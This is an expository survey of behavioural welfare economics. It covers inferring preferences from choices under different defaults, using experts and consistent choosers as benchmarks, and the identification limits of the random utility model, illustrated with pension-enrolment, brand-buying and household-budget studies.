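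Frame separability seems reasonable here. It could fail if employees took automatic enrolment as advice from their employer and changed their minds about what was good for them. Goldin and Reck cite evidence against this: employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate.

Frame exogeneity requires that people hired before and after April 1998 would have behaved alike under the same policy. Goldin and Reck consider the two groups similar, but their *Online Appendix* (2018) also shows some differences. In the later group, 58 percent earned less than $30,000 and 37 percent were younger than 30, compared with 48 and 31 percent in the earlier group. With thousands of people in each group, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Young and low-paid employees were also less inclined to join the plan, so under automatic enrolment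 the earlier group might have shown a somewhat higher figure than 85.9 percent. If so, the true share of consistent choosers who prefer enrolment is a little above 77.7 percent.

### Groups that are not comparable

Larger differences between the groups can make the result meaningless. In *Which Way to Nudge*, Goldin describes a sandwich shop that gives each customer a free apple or orange. When the apples are more prominent, 80 percent of customers take one. When the oranges are more prominent, 40 percent take an apple. If the same sort of customers come in under both arrangements, the formula implies that 60 percent are consistent and that two thirds of those prefer apples. The other 40 percent take whichever fruit is more prominent.

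Another example is a firm with two equally large offices. In the first, employees have to sign up for a pension plan, and 40 percent do. The second enrols everyone automatically, and 80 percent stay in. These are the same figures as in the sandwich shop, so the formula again gives 60 percent consistent choosers, 67 percent of whom prefer the plan.

But suppose the default affects no one, and the offices employ people with different preferences, so that 40 percent like the plan in the first office and 80 percent in the second. Then every employee is a consistent chooser, and 60 percent of all employees like the plan. An observer using the formula would get both figures wrong and would conclude that 40 percent of employees follow the default, when none do.

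Something similar can easily happen outside an experiment. If managers introduce automatic enrolment where employees have been asking for a pension, the people under the two defaults will differ in this way. The observer would notice a problem if the offices had the opposite policies, since enrolment would then be 80 percent where employees have to sign up and 40 percent where the firm enrols them. But when the difference in preferences runs in the same direction as the expected effect of the default, the observer cannot detect the problem from the two percentages. Observing more employees in each office would make the estimates more precise but would not reduce the bias.

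Data from an earlier period can help. Suppose both offices originally required employees to sign up, and enrolment was 40 percent in one and 80 percent in the other. The second office then introduced automatic enrolment, and neither figure changed. Goldin and Reck explain how to use this kind of comparison, called *difference in differences*. The observer assumes that, without the new policy, enrolment in the second office would have changed as much as it did in the first, which was not at all. So 80 percent of employees in the second office would have joined under either default. Putting 0.80 into the formula for both Y(0) and Y(1) shows that all of them are consistent choosers and that 80 percent of them prefer the plan. This result is correct but applies only to the second office, because the first never changed its default.

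### Mistakes that people make under both frames

The consistency principle fails if something other than the frame leads people to make the same mistake every time. Goldin and Reck's example is *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately.

Suppose people can have $100 today or $110 in a month, and the observer randomly varies which is the default. One person, when judging calmly, values a dollar in a month at 98 cents today. The $110 is then worth $107.80, so waiting is better. But at the moment of choice, this person multiplies the value of anything in the future by 0.7. The $110 seems worth only about $75, so the person takes the $100 whichever option is the default. The observer counts this person as a consistent chooser who is better off with $100 today.

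The formula still correctly identifies what consistent choosers choose when the default does not influence them, but finding out what is good for them also requires accounting for present bias. Goldin and Reck suggest varying the dates as well. If both payments are a month further away, the same person values the $100 at about $69 and the $110 at about $74, and decides to wait. By comparing choices at the two sets of dates, the observer can estimate how strong the bias is. This comparison does not establish whether the person is better off waiting. The example assumes that the calm judgement is correct, which people who share Infante and colleagues' doubts about Joe and his cake might dispute.

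In some models, present bias leads employees to put off filling in the forms, but they choose well when they eventually fill them in. In these models, someone who joins the plan under both defaults, or stays out of it under both, is still doing what is best for them.

At the insurance firm, young and low-paid employees were the least likely to prefer enrolment. Present bias could explain this, but so could expecting to leave within two years, because employees who left that early could not keep the firm's contributions. Goldin and Reck find that the estimated preference for enrolment was much higher in demographic groups whose members tended to stay for two years. In their regression, differences in estimated preferences account for over 90 percent of the variation in how many people stayed.

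This suggests that many employees had good reasons for staying out. It does not rule out present bias, because a bias that lowered enrolment by the same amount in every group would not change the pattern. Groups with high turnover may also be more impatient.

### People who defy the frame

Some people do the opposite of what a frame encourages. *The death of defaults?* (Collins, 2015) reports a talk in which Benartzi described online experiments where people went out of their way to untick pre-ticked boxes. If everyone reacted like this, the observer could relabel the frames, but a problem arises when some people follow the frame and others defy it.

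Suppose a share α of the population defies the frame, choosing option 1 under frame 0 and option 0 under frame 1. The observer mistakes these people for consistent choosers under both frames. Y(0) is therefore α higher than the population share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1, and 1 − Y(1) is α higher than the population share of those who prefer option 0. This adds α to the formula's numerator and 2α to its denominator, which moves the result towards one half. If the result is above 50 percent, the true share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1 is at least that high. At the insurance firm, at least 77.7 percent of consistent choosers prefer enrolment, however many employees defy the default.

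For the whole population, the consequences can be more serious. Imagine 100 customers in a sandwich shop like Goldin's:

| Customers | When apples are prominent | When oranges are prominent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who always take apples | apple | apple |
| 10 who always take oranges | orange | orange |
| 30 who follow the display | apple | orange |
| 30 who defy the display | orange | apple |

Under each arrangement, 60 of the 100 customers take an apple, so the display seems to have no effect and most customers seem to prefer apples. But if the 60 customers whose choices vary are all better off with an orange, 70 of the 100 prefer oranges. Each of those 60 mistakenly takes an apple under one arrangement, and the total stays the same because half of them do so under each.

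Without monotonicity, the share of the population that prefers option 1 can range from Y(0) − (1 − Y(1)), or zero if this is negative, to Y(0) + Y(1), or 100 percent if the sum exceeds that. For the insurance firm, the range widens from 49.1–85.9 percent to 35–100 percent.

Both ends of the wider range are possible only if every employee who opted out of automatic enrolment, 14.1 percent of the workforce, would have joined the plan if the firm had not enrolled them. It is hard to see why so many people would do this with their pensions. A small number of defiers makes little difference. If 2 percent of employees defy the default, 79.6 percent of consistent choosers prefer enrolment, and the range for the whole workforce is 47.1 to 87.9 percent.

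Goldin and Reck cannot test monotonicity directly, because they see each employee under only one default. They show that enrolment was higher under the automatic policy in every group they could distinguish by income, age, sex and ethnicity. A fall in any group would have refuted the assumption, but a rise is weaker evidence for it, because enrolment would also rise if 30 percent of a group followed the default and 5 percent defied it.

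### More than two options

The method extends to larger menus if the options have a natural order. Suppose people choose between basic, medium and full insurance. One group reads a description that emphasises the price, and a comparable group reads one that emphasises the benefits. In the first group, 50 percent choose basic, 30 percent medium and 20 percent full insurance. In the second, the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent.

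Goldin and Reck assume that emphasising the benefits never leads anyone to buy less insurance, and that each person's best plan is one of the plans they would choose under the two descriptions, or lies between them. The observer can then divide the menu in two at any point and treat it as a choice between two options. Between 30 and 50 percent of people are best off with basic insurance, and between 20 and 40 percent with full insurance. For medium insurance, the range is 10 to 50 percent, even though exactly 30 percent choose it under each description, because those who choose it in the first group may be different kinds of people from those who choose it in the second.

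When options have no natural order, an observer can still use comparable groups to test a model of how frames work. Cheung and Masatlioglu consider a shop that can highlight any of its products. In their model, highlighting a product makes it more attractive to some or all customers and doesn't change how attractive the other products are. Customers may differ in their tastes and in how strongly they respond to highlighting, and each chooses the product they find most attractive.

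Suppose 70 percent of customers choose product a when the shop highlights nothing, 45 percent when it highlights only b, 45 percent when it highlights only c, and 10 percent when it highlights both. These shares are incompatible with the model, even though they look like what one would expect from customers who are attracted to highlighted products. Highlighting b alone draws 25 percent of customers away from a, and so does highlighting c alone. A customer who would stick with a in both cases prefers it to the highlighted b and to the highlighted c, and so would also choose it when the shop highlights both. At most 50 percent of customers can therefore leave a, so at least 20 percent must still choose it.

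## Controlling for observable differences

When people in a data set clearly want different things, an analyst can divide them into cells by recorded characteristics. One cell might contain women in their thirties who earn between $30,000 and $39,000. Benkert and Netzer have this kind of division in mind when they mention people whose preferences are identical after controlling for observables. But economists use the phrase for two different assumptions.

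The stronger assumption is that everyone in a cell has the same welfare preference. The weaker one is that, within a cell, people who choose well and people who choose badly have the same distribution of preferences. Suppose a cell contains 100 employees, of whom 60 make a considered decision about a pension plan and 40 keep the default. Under the stronger assumption, either all 100 want to be in the plan or none do. The weaker assumption also allows 45 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 to want it, which is 75 percent of each group. The stronger assumption implies the weaker one, because the two percentages are then both zero or both 100.

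Under the stronger assumption, an observer can treat a whole cell as one person. The assumption is false if two employees in the same cell choose against opposite defaults, provided that only consistent choosers ever choose against a default. At the insurance firm that Goldin and Reck studied, 49 percent of employees want to be in the pension plan whatever the default, and 14 percent want to stay out. For the assumption to hold, pay, age, sex and ethnicity would have to separate these two groups perfectly, which is hard to believe.

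The weaker assumption is enough to estimate how many people in a cell prefer each option, or how many are making a mistake, which is all most studies need. Researchers can't use it to infer what any particular employee wants. It is harder to test because it concerns the preferences of people whose choices do not reveal them. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence instead.

### Experts as a benchmark

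One way to apply the weaker assumption is to find people who know a product well and assume that others would choose like them if they knew as much. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) uses this method to study why people pay extra for well-known brands. In 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same dosage and active ingredient, for $1.99. Some customers may have good reasons to pay the extra $4.30, such as more reliable manufacturing or the comfort of a familiar name, but others may overestimate how much better Bayer is.

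In their model, a household buys the national brand if it believes the brand is worth at least the extra price. A household that thinks Bayer is worth $5 more than the store brand will pay the extra $4.30 for it. If Bayer is really worth only $1 more to this household, the household loses $3.30. The researchers observe what the household buys but not what the brand is really worth to it.

Their data come from a panel run by the market research company Nielsen, in which 125,114 American households scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2011. In surveys, panel members gave their occupations and were tested on the active ingredients of five brands of headache remedy. Pharmacists identified 89 percent of the ingredients, compared with 59 percent for the average respondent.

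Bronnenberg and colleagues compare only products that match on every physical attribute Nielsen records, apart from package size. They also compare purchases made in the same chain, region and quarter, and control for income, age, ethnicity, household composition and home ownership.

National brands account for 26 percent of the headache remedies that the average household buys, but only 9 percent of those bought by households in which a pharmacist does most of the shopping. With all the controls, pharmacists and physicians together are 15 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to buy the store brand. Some of the national-brand purchases in pharmacists' households may be due to stores running out of their own brand, or to other members of the household. Among pharmacists who live alone, the national-brand share is 5 percent, though this is based on only 22 people.

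The researchers repeated the analysis for salt, sugar and baking soda, with chefs as the experts. National brands' share of these purchases is 12 percentage points lower for chefs than for similar non-chefs.

To conclude from these gaps that other shoppers are making mistakes, one needs four premises:

1. Experts buy the brand that is better for them at the price.
2. Experts and other shoppers choose between the same products under the same conditions.
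3. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the true value of the national brand has the same distribution for experts as for others.
4. Learning what experts know would not change how much anyone benefits from the brand.

If all four hold, shoppers would buy national brands as rarely as experts with the same characteristics do if they were equally well informed. The 15-point gap is then the share of purchases in which shoppers wrongly choose the national brand, minus the share in which they wrongly choose the store brand. The total share of mistaken purchases may be higher, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

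Bronnenberg and colleagues describe their key assumption as equal true preferences, which could be read to mean that every shopper in a cell values the brand equally. If that were so, all the experts in a cell would make the same choice at the same price. But the comparison of percentages works even if some experts have good reasons to prefer Bayer, as long as the same percentage of other shoppers do.

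### Do pharmacists differ only in what they know?

The most doubtful premise is that experts and other people value brands alike, because people do not become pharmacists at random. Pharmacists may be thriftier than other people or less impressed by advertising. Bronnenberg and colleagues test several such explanations.

Income is unlikely to explain the gap, because richer households buy fewer store brands, and physicians and pharmacists earn more than most people. Education and social status do not seem to explain it either. Lawyers resemble physicians in both but buy more national-brand headache remedies. Nurses have less schooling and earn less than lawyers, but they know far more about headache remedies and buy more store brands.

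Pharmacists might also get free samples or staff discounts, which would violate the premise that everyone chooses under the same conditions. But among shoppers who were not in paid work, those whose last job was pharmacist or physician were still 14 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. The estimate for the full sample also stays between 11 and 22 points when the researchers compare purchases in the same store and week, control for total grocery spending or use a different statistical model.

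Health professionals choose similar active ingredients to other people, and make similar choices between tablets and gelcaps. This makes it more plausible that they also have similar tastes in attributes that Nielsen does not record, though their taste for brands could still differ.

Thrift should affect other purchases too. Pharmacists and physicians are no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda. The estimated difference is 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 5. The result for chefs is less reassuring, because they are 11 points more likely than other people to buy store-brand headache remedies, almost the same as their gap for salt and sugar. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over to headache remedies. Chefs may also care less about brands in general, but this doesn't fit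 the rest of their shopping very well, since being a chef reduces the probability of buying a national brand by only 2 percent on average across 241 kinds of food and drink.

The most direct test compares experts with other well-informed people. Among shoppers who knew all five active ingredients and fully agreed that store brands are "just as safe", the gap in store-brand buying between pharmacists or physicians and everyone else falls from 15 points to 3, which is not statistically different from zero. If pharmacists bought store brands out of thrift, they should buy them more often than equally knowledgeable people in other jobs.

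I find this test less conclusive than it looks. The estimate is imprecise enough that the data are compatible with a gap of up to 10 points. These shoppers also buy store brands 87 percent of the time, which leaves little room for a gap. And people outside the health professions who know all the ingredients may be unusual, because, as Bronnenberg and colleagues point out, people who want to save money may both buy store brands and read labels. If so, the test compares pharmacists with especially thrifty people, and a small gap does not show that pharmacists have ordinary tastes. This is also why occupation is a better measure of knowledge than a quiz, since people rarely become pharmacists in order to save money on medicine.

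Any remaining difference in tastes may well make the estimate too low. Physicians probably care at least as much as other people about the quality of medicines, and chefs about the quality of food, so if national brands were better, these experts should be especially willing to pay for them. They do seem more willing to when there is a real difference in quality. Knowledge has less effect on purchases of eye care products, and contact lens solution is the only health product for which the researchers found professionals recommending national brands.

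The premise that knowledge does not change the benefit could be false because of placebo effects. If Bayer relieves headaches better because people believe in it, telling them that the store brand is identical could leave them worse off. Pharmacists' purchases would then show what is best for pharmacists but not for people who believe in the brand.

Even if all the premises hold, the mistakes cost the average household little. Using further assumptions about tastes and prices, Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that it would gain $7.92 a year if it chose health products as well as a pharmacist or physician does and food as well as a chef does.

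### Physicians as patients, and employees who know their insurance

Mistakes in medical care can be much more serious. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) compare physicians' first births with those of other mothers from educated families in California and Texas. After controlling for medical risks and personal characteristics, they find that physicians were 7 percent less likely to have a caesarean section in California and 8.5 percent less likely in Texas. Their explanation is that obstetricians often earn more from a caesarean and find it harder to persuade a well-informed patient to have an unnecessary one.

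Johnson and Rehavi's California data suggest that the difference in caesarean rates did not result from physicians having a stronger initial preference for vaginal birth. Physicians and non-physicians were equally likely to schedule a caesarean in advance, and the whole difference came from operations that followed an attempt at labour. In Texas, mothers in the most relevant specialties, such as obstetrics and surgery, had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of non-physicians, compared with only about 1 point for other physicians. If hospitals simply treated physicians with more deference, specialty should not matter so much.

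Some Californian hospitals belong to an insurer that pays most of its doctors a salary and saves money when they perform fewer caesareans. The caesarean rate among mothers who were not physicians was almost 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere, while the rate among physician mothers was about the same in both. Physicians were therefore more likely than other mothers to have a caesarean in the insurer's hospitals and less likely elsewhere. A general preference among physicians for vaginal birth cannot explain this reversal. The comparison could still be misleading if physicians and other mothers had different reasons for choosing the insurer's hospitals.

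*Health Insurance for “Humans”* (Handel and Kolstad, 2013) measures knowledge directly instead of relying on occupation. Handel and Kolstad surveyed employees of a large firm about its two health plans and linked their answers to their plan choices and medical claims. Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments, but one had lower premiums and left employees to pay more of their own medical costs. About 20 percent of employees wrongly believed that the other, more comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors or treatments, and another 30 percent were unsure. These employees were much more likely to choose that plan.

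An analyst who saw only the choices could mistake this confusion for fear of risk. Without the survey answers, but allowing for employees' tendency to stay in their old plan, Handel and Kolstad estimate that the average employee would accept an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing a smaller sum only if that sum were below $812. When they include what employees know and how much hassle employees expect, the figure rises to $913. Someone who did not mind risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000. Their welfare calculations also require a version of the fourth premise, that misunderstanding a plan affects whether people choose it but not how good it is for them once they are enrolled.

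### Consistent choosers as the benchmark

With defaults, there may be no occupation or quiz that identifies the people who choose well. Goldin and Reck use consistent choosers as the benchmark instead. The observer can't tell exactly who they are, but can estimate how many there are in each cell and what they prefer.

Let Cᵢ be 1 if person i is a consistent chooser and 0 otherwise, and let Xᵢ stand for the person's recorded characteristics. As before, Bᵢ is the option that is better for this person. Goldin and Reck assume

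cov(Bᵢ, Cᵢ | Xᵢ = x) = 0

for every cell x, and call this *conditional consistency independence*. With two options, it means that the same share of consistent choosers and of everyone else in the cell prefers option 1. This is the weaker of the two assumptions described at the start of the section.

Frame exogeneity now has to hold only within each cell. In the pension data, employees hired before and after the default changed can differ in pay or age, as long as those with the same characteristics would have behaved alike under the same default.

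The observer first applies the formula for consistent choosers to each cell separately:

p(x) = Y(0, x) / (Y(0, x) + 1 − Y(1, x)),

where Y(0, x) and Y(1, x) are the shares of people in cell x who choose option 1 under each frame. The next step is to average p(x) over all cells, weighting each cell by its share of the whole population. To estimate what people who follow the frame prefer, the observer weights each cell by its share of those people.

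Suppose half of a firm's employees are well paid and half are poorly paid:

| | Well paid | Poorly paid | All employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join when they have to sign up | 72% | 20% | 46% |
| Stay in when the firm enrols them | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| Consistent choosers | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer the plan | 90% | 50% | 77% |

If the consistent choosers in each cell are representative of that cell, 90 percent of well-paid employees and 50 percent of poorly paid ones prefer the plan. Each group is half of the workforce, so 70 percent of all employees prefer it. Three quarters of those who follow the default are poorly paid, so only 60 percent of them prefer it. Without dividing the employees into cells, the observer would find that 77 percent of consistent choosers prefer the plan and might assume the same of everyone. That estimate would be too high because only a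 third of the consistent choosers are poorly paid.

### Choosing actively because more is at stake

Conditional consistency independence is plausible if people follow defaults because of general habits or abilities unrelated to the decision. It tends to fail if they override a default only when the decision matters enough to them. Goldin and Reck model the second case as bounded rationality. Let Δuᵢ be what person i gains from being in the plan, which is negative if the person is better off outside it, and let γᵢ be the effort of considering an option other than the default. The person chooses consistently if |Δuᵢ| is greater than γᵢ and otherwise keeps the default.

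Suppose 100 employees have the same pay, age, sex and ethnicity. Sixty are better off in the plan, and 45 of them gain enough to sign up for it, perhaps because they expect to stay long enough to keep the firm's contributions. Forty are better off outside it, but only 15 of them need the money badly enough to opt out. So 45 employees join when they have to sign up, and 85 stay in when the firm enrols them. Of the 60 consistent choosers, 45 always choose the plan and 15 always reject it. The observer therefore concludes that 75 percent of all 100 employees prefer the plan, although the true figure is 60 percent.

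Adding more employees with the same characteristics would not correct the error. Better records might correct it if they showed who has a lot at stake, for example by including savings, debts and how long people expect to stay at the firm. The assumption can also hold by chance, if people on both sides have the same amount at stake. It is roughly right if people differ much more in how hard they find the paperwork than in how much they stand to gain, and difficulty with paperwork is unrelated to wanting the plan.

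This objection applies less to experts, since few people choose an occupation because of what they have at stake in buying aspirin or salt.

### What employees who follow the default prefer

At the insurance firm, 77.7 percent of consistent choosers prefer enrolment. If consistency is unrelated to preference, the same is true of the whole workforce. To test whether the two are unrelated, Goldin and Reck divide employees into groups by pay, age, sex and ethnicity. In groups where the share of consistent choosers is 10 percentage points higher, the share of those choosers who prefer enrolment is about 8 points higher on average (the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.78). If consistency and preference were unrelated, one would expect no such pattern.

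Pay accounts for much of this. Employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned less than $20,000. Consistent choosers in the higher-paid group were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment than those in the lower-paid group. This evidence is indirect, because it compares groups and the observer cannot see who is consistent within each one. In principle, an opposite relationship within groups could cancel out the one between them, but Goldin and Reck see little reason to expect this.

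If consistent choosers are at least as likely as others to prefer enrolment, 77.7 percent is the most that the figure for the whole workforce can be. The range of 49.1 to 85.9 percent then narrows to between 49.1 and 77.7 percent. To get a single number, Goldin and Reck have to assume more:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer enrolment | Share of the workforce who prefer enrolment |
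|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent choosers with the same pay, age, sex and ethnicity | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They have too little at stake to override the default | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The last row uses the bounded rationality model. Within each group, Goldin and Reck assume that overriding the default takes everyone the same effort and that gains from enrolment follow a bell curve. The people who join when they have to sign up are at one end of the curve, and those who opt out of automatic enrolment are at the other. The sizes of these two ends determine where zero lies on the curve, and so how many people in between gain from enrolment.

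If the whole workforce is treated as one group, for example, the upper end contains 49.1 percent of employees and the lower end 14.1 percent. On a bell curve with ends of these sizes, about 70 percent of people are above zero, close to the 69.2 percent that Goldin and Reck get by analysing each group separately. Employees who follow the default are in the middle of the curve, where gains and losses are small, and they are split between above and below zero much more evenly than the people at the two ends.

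The 75.0 and 69.2 percent figures come from opposite assumptions about why people with the same characteristics differ in consistency. The 75.0 percent figure rests on the assumption that these differences are unrelated to what people want, and the 69.2 percent figure on the assumption that they depend only on what people stand to gain or lose. The true figure may well lie between the two, but it could also lie outside that range. If clever employees are both more consistent and keener on the plan than others with the same pay, age, sex and ethnicity, for example, 75.0 percent is too high. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it can't be tested with the two enrolment rates.

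All three estimates imply that a clear majority of the workforce prefers enrolment. The estimates differ more for the employees whose enrolment the default decides. If 70.9 percent of these employees prefer to be in the plan, automatic enrolment goes against the interests of the other 29.1 percent. If only 56.1 percent do, it goes against the interests of 43.9 percent, although under that model none of these employees has much at stake.

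### Making the default easier to override

Another way to learn about people who follow the default is to help some of them choose for themselves. Goldin and Reck use the term *decision-quality instrument* for something that changes how easily a frame sways people without changing which option they prefer. For example, a firm could simplify the opt-out form, or an experimenter could make the decision harder by setting a time limit or asking people to memorise a ten-digit number.

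Goldin and Reck illustrate this with the internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose the company randomly assigns customers to an opt-in or opt-out policy and also to a complicated or simple form:

| | Complicated form | Simple form |
|---|---|---|
| Share their data when they have to opt in | 40% | 45% |
| Keep their data private when they have to opt out | 35% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
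| Consistent choosers who prefer sharing | 53% | 47% |

The simple form makes an additional 20 percent of all customers choose consistently. The share of all customers who choose consistently and prefer sharing rises by only 5 percentage points, from 40 to 45 percent. So among the customers who choose consistently only with the simple form, 5 of every 20, or 25 percent, prefer sharing. An observer who assumed that these customers were like the original consistent choosers would have estimated 53 percent.

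In general, if Y(D, Z) is the share of people who choose option 1 under frame D, with Z equal to 1 for the simple form and 0 for the complicated one, the share of these people who prefer option 1 is

(Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)) / ([Y(0, 1) + 1 − Y(1, 1)] − [Y(0, 0) + 1 − Y(1, 0)]).

The numerator is the increase in consistent choosers who prefer option 1, and the denominator is the increase in all consistent choosers.

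The experiment also narrows the range for the whole population. With the complicated form, the company knows only that between 40 and 65 percent of customers prefer sharing. With the simple form, the range is 45 to 50 percent, because only 5 percent of customers still follow the default. If the simple form had made everyone consistent, the company would know the exact figure.

A regulator deciding whether to require the simple form needs to know only about the 20 percent of customers whose choices depend on it. To draw conclusions about customers who follow the default even with the simple form, the regulator would need a further assumption about how they differ from the rest.

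The method requires people's assignment to frames and forms to be unrelated to how they would choose. The simple form must make some people consistent without making anyone less consistent. The assumptions about consistent choosers and the direction of the frame's effect must hold with both forms.

The form must also leave people's preferences unchanged. This is plausible for a shorter form but less so for financial advice, which Goldin and Reck mention as another possible instrument for the pension plan. An adviser might help employees work out what they already want, or might persuade them to save more. Goldin and Reck suggest testing for this by offering the same help where the default or other frame has no effect and seeing whether people's choices change. If they do, the help is probably changing more than how easily people are swayed by a frame.

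## What single choices reveal about a mixed population

Even if everyone always chooses what is best for them, an observer who sees each person choose only once generally cannot work out how rankings of the options are distributed across the population when there are four or more options. The observer can still answer many questions about welfare, as long as people's tastes do not determine which menus they face.

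### The random utility model

Economists study this problem with the *random utility model*, which describes a population by the share of people who hold each possible ranking. Let p(≻) be the share with ranking ≻. If everyone takes their favourite of the available options, the share who choose option x from menu M is

P(x | M) = Σ p(≻),

where the sum runs over all rankings that place x above everything else in M. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, give the example of a choice between cars from Ford, GM and Chrysler. The share of buyers who choose Ford is the share with the ranking Ford ≻ GM ≻ Chrysler plus the share with Ford ≻ Chrysler ≻ GM. The word "random" refers to which person the observer happens to see, and nobody in the population has to choose at random.

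To combine choices from different menus, the observer has to assume that p is the same for every menu. The people who face {a, b}, for example, must have the same mix of rankings as those who face {a, b, c}. Random assignment of menus guarantees this, just as random assignment of defaults guarantees Goldin and Reck's frame exogeneity.

### Which choice shares are possible

The model rules out some choice shares. For example, adding an option to a menu cannot raise the share of an existing option, because anyone who picks that option from the larger menu also prefers it to everything else in the smaller one.

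*Introductory notes on stochastic rationality* (Border, 2007) describes a less obvious restriction. Three comparable groups each choose between two options. In the first group, 75 percent choose a over b, in the second, 75 percent choose b over c, and in the third, 75 percent choose c over a. No population of people with consistent rankings could produce these figures. Anyone who prefers c to a must also prefer c to b or b to a, wherever b comes in their ranking. Only 25 percent prefer c to b and only 25 percent prefer b to a, so at most 50 percent can prefer c to a.

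The same cycle can occur with majorities of two thirds instead of three quarters if a third of the population ranks the options a ≻ b ≻ c, a third b ≻ c ≻ a and a third c ≻ a ≻ b. If everybody had the same ranking and chose by it, each majority would be unanimous and no cycle could arise. In a varied population, a cycle of majorities is evidence of irrational choice only if the majorities are large enough.

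Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that covers every case. It applies to any list of choices, each consisting of a menu and one option from it, with repetitions allowed. The shares of people who make each choice must add up to no more than the largest number of choices on the list that a single ranking could produce. In Border's example, the list is a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. The shares add up to 2.25, but a single ranking can produce at most two of the three choices.

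The condition is necessary because the total for a population is the average number of listed choices that its members would make, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. McFadden and Richter proved that it is also sufficient, so if every possible list passes, some distribution of rankings explains all the shares. Stoye (2018) gives a one-paragraph proof in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*. The proof treats the choice shares as a weighted average of the choices that people with each ranking would make, and shows that any shares that are not such an average fail for some list. Border points out that, instead of checking every list, an analyst can use linear programming, a standard computer method, to search directly for weights that reproduce the shares.

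### A test on British household budgets

In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2016) applied this idea to the British Family Expenditure Survey, which collects spending data from a new sample of households each year. The menu is the household's budget, meaning all the combinations of goods it could afford at that year's prices.

If a household facing one of two budgets picks goods that would cost less than the whole of the second budget, it would be better off with the second, which would buy the same goods and leave money to spare. Likewise, a household facing the second budget would be better off with the first if it picks goods that would cost less than the whole of the first. No household with a consistent ranking can make both choices, so the shares of households making each one cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Kitamura and Stoye extend this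 test to many budgets by listing every combination of such choices that a rational household could make. They then test whether some mixture of these households matches the observed shares closely enough that chance could explain the difference.

The study used 26,341 observations of households with a car and at least one child from 1975 to 1999, between 715 and 1,509 per year. It analysed seven or eight consecutive years at a time and divided spending into three, four or five categories, such as food, services and clothing. The longest list of possible types of rational household had 336,467 entries.

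In most periods, no mixture of rational households fitted the estimated shares exactly, but the discrepancies were small and none of the 75 tests was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.13). In one case, two shares that should have totalled at most 100 percent totalled 100.6 percent. Kitamura and Stoye explain that when two budgets are very similar, the true total is often just below 100 percent, so sampling error can easily push the estimate above that limit.

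This does not show that the households were rational, because a test can miss violations. In simulations with three budgets and 1,000 observations per budget, Kitamura and Stoye's test rejected the most serious violations at least 97 percent of the time but missed many smaller ones.

The test also depends on preferences being distributed in the same way each year. Kitamura and Stoye acknowledge that the population changed slowly over the period and suggest controlling for observable characteristics. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that a constant distribution is more plausible over shorter periods, which is a reason to analyse a few years at a time.

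### Two populations with the same choice shares

Suppose the model is true and the observer knows exactly what share of the population would choose each option from every menu. With three options, this is enough to work out how many people hold each ranking. For example, if 70 percent choose b from {b, c} and 40 percent choose b from {a, b, c}, then 30 percent switch from b to a when a becomes available, so their ranking must be a ≻ b ≻ c. Similar subtractions give the shares of the other five rankings.

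With four options, this is no longer always possible. Peter Fishburn showed this with two populations that have no ranking in common:

- In population 1, half the people rank the options a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and half rank them b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c.
- In population 2, half rank them a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c and half rank them b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d.

There are 11 menus with at least two options, and the two populations choose identically from all of them:

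| Menu | Choices in population 1 | Choices in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, with or without c and d (4 menus) | half a, half b | half a, half b |
| a with c, d or both (3 menus) | all a | all a |
| b with c, d or both (3 menus) | all b | all b |
| {c, d} | half c, half d | half c, half d |

Everyone in both populations prefers a and b to c and d. The observer therefore sees how a person ranks c and d only when neither a nor b is available, and has no record of how that person ranks a and b. People who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in population 1, but prefer d to c in population 2.

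Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, prove that if two populations have the same choice shares for every menu, a series of exchanges turns one into the other. In each exchange, two people who have the same options in the top part of their rankings, but order both the top and the bottom parts differently, swap their bottom parts. For example, people with the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c end up with a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c and b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d. An exchange never alters the choice shares.

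An observer could tell the two populations apart by seeing the same people choose from both {a, b} and {c, d}. More data on single choices would not help, because in the example the observer already knows every share exactly.

### Which questions about welfare remain open

The difference between the two populations matters when a decision depends on how people's preferences in one comparison relate to their preferences in another. Suppose a canteen gives everyone fruit a on Mondays and fruit c on Tuesdays, and plans to replace a with b and c with d. In population 1, half the people would lose on both days and the other half would gain on both, while in population 2 everyone would gain on one day and lose on the other. The observer knows that half the people would lose on each day, but can't tell whether the same people would lose on both days.

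The same problem arises when someone uses one choice to predict another. A shop might want to know whether to recommend c or d to a customer who chose a over b. The right recommendation is always c in population 1 and always d in population 2.

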